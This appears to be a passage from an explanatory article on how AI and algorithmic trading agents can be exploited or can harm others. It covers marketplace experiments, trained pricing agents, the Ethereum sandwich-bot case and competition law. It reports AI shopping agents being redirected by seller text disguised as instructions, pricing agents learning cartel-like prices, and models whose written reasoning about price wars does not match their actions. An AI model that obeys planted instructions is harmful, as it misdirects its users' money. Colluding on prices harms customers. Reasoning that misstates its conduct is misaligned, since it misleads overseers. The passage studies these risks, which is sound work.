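Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses cheat in their descriptions with invented awards or reviews, scare stories about competitors, or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Nearly all of these tactics failed against Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the customer's agent ran on GPT-4o or one of two small open models, the false instructions often redirected every payment to the cheating business.

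All the models shared a weakness that a seller could exploit without deception. They accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Being first was typically worth 10 to 30 times as much as being third. A seller that discovered this could answer instantly and raise its price. But the sellers in this experiment didn't learn from one sale to the next, and the cheating descriptions were fixed texts, so the study doesn't measure how much an adaptive seller would earn from these weaknesses.

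Tran and Yu went further by training a small language model as a seller. In their game, two firms repeatedly set prices, and customers gradually switch to the cheaper one. They trained the model against three different rivals, then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself.

| Rival during training | Did the rival adapt? | Profit when paired with a copy | Reaction to a 10% price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
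| A copy of the agent | Yes, it was learning too | About the competitive level | None |
| A program that copied the agent's last price | By a fixed rule | 1.50 times the competitive level | None |
| A program that kept undercutting unless a price war deterred it | By a fixed rule | 1.49 times the competitive level | Matches the cut |

The last two agents charged the same high prices and earned nearly the same profits, but a rival could exploit one more easily than the other. The agent trained against the copying program had learned to avoid price cuts because its own cuts always ended up hurting it, but it had never needed to respond to a rival's cut. A rival that cut its price by 10% gained about 0.39 of a round's competitive profit against this agent, but lost 0.18 against the agent that matched cuts.

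This protection was fragile. Tran and Yu repeated the training nine times, and a 10% price cut was unprofitable in only four runs. Even in those runs, a rival could usually gain by cutting its price by up to 5%.

The agents also never learned the best response to the undercutting program, which was to start a costly price war that would stop it for ten rounds. They tried this only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 opportunities, too rarely to learn that it was profitable. When Tran and Yu forced a price war in one out of ten cases, the agent learned the response every time, but mostly used it only in situations like those where they had forced it. Another limit on adversarial training is that a suitable opponent is not enough if the agent tries the right defense too rarely.

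Among untrained sellers, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished cheating. It matched a 10% price cut in full, but prices reached cartel-like levels in just two of eight sessions. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some other models also wrote about price wars but never started one, so an agent's written reasoning isn't reliable evidence of how it will respond to a rival.

### The Ethereum trading bots

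Trading programs have also lost real money to people who studied how they trade. Some traders on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions), run bots that profit from other people's orders. As 凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪，法官称欺诈指控须以撒谎为前提* (2026) explains, such a bot makes a "sandwich" by buying just before someone else's purchase and selling just after it. The bot's first trade raises the price the other buyer pays.

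In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from the owners of such bots in about 12 seconds. Prosecutors said that they had prepared for months, lured the bots into trades and exploited a flaw in software used by most of Ethereum's validators, which check transactions before adding them to the ledger. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* that the brothers had been charged with wire fraud and with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering.

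The defense argued that this was a legitimate trading strategy. After a three-week trial and three days of deliberation, the jury could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). Clarke acquitted both men on November 16, 2026, so they will not face a second trial. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that she found no evidence of the material misrepresentations that the fraud charges required, and that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct." Clarke did not decide whether the brothers had acted morally or broken some other law.

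As in the Timber Hill case, the owners of the exploited programs could not rely on criminal law to protect them. A better trading strategy might not have prevented their losses either, because those losses depended on a software flaw as well as on the bots' predictable behavior. The guarantees for learning algorithms all assume that the market carries out trades according to its rules.

### Hard to exploit, but harmful to others

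The bots harmed other people even when they worked as their owners intended. So if no opponent can profit from an agent, the agent's behavior may still harm someone else when combined with that of others.

In Kyle's market, two informed traders can be safe from each other and still harm others. If both trade less aggressively than they would in competition, and each reliably punishes cheating for long enough to make it unprofitable, neither can exploit the other. But if the market maker keeps the same pricing rule, it loses an average of about $590 per round to them instead of breaking even. If it raises its price impact to break even again, the noise traders lose about 6% more than when the informed traders competed. The price also becomes less informative, rising to only about $105 instead of $106.67 when the asset is worth $110.

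A stronger guarantee for the learner can even make outsiders worse off. In the earlier example of the rival that copied spreads, a market maker with low external regret quoted a narrow spread, while one with low policy regret would keep it wide at its customers' expense. Joint non-manipulability doesn't help those customers, because it only protects a group of learners from an outsider who tries to steer them.

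Outsiders may benefit when an agent is easy to exploit. If several Q-learners trade too cautiously, a more aggressive rival can take some of their profit, and its orders move the price closer to the asset's value.

The right remedy depends on why the agents don't compete. If they have learned badly, their owners have a reason to improve them, and better algorithms should restore competition. But if they punish cheating, each owner may be content with the result, so an outside authority would have to act. Competition law usually targets agreements between people, but Goldstein argues that regulators need a different approach because programs can reach the same outcome without communicating or intending anything.

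Tran and Yu's test looks for whether agents punish cheating, rather than for intent. Prices and profits were almost the same whether or not the agents did so, so a regulator would have to copy the agents and their market, or build a realistic replica, to run the test.
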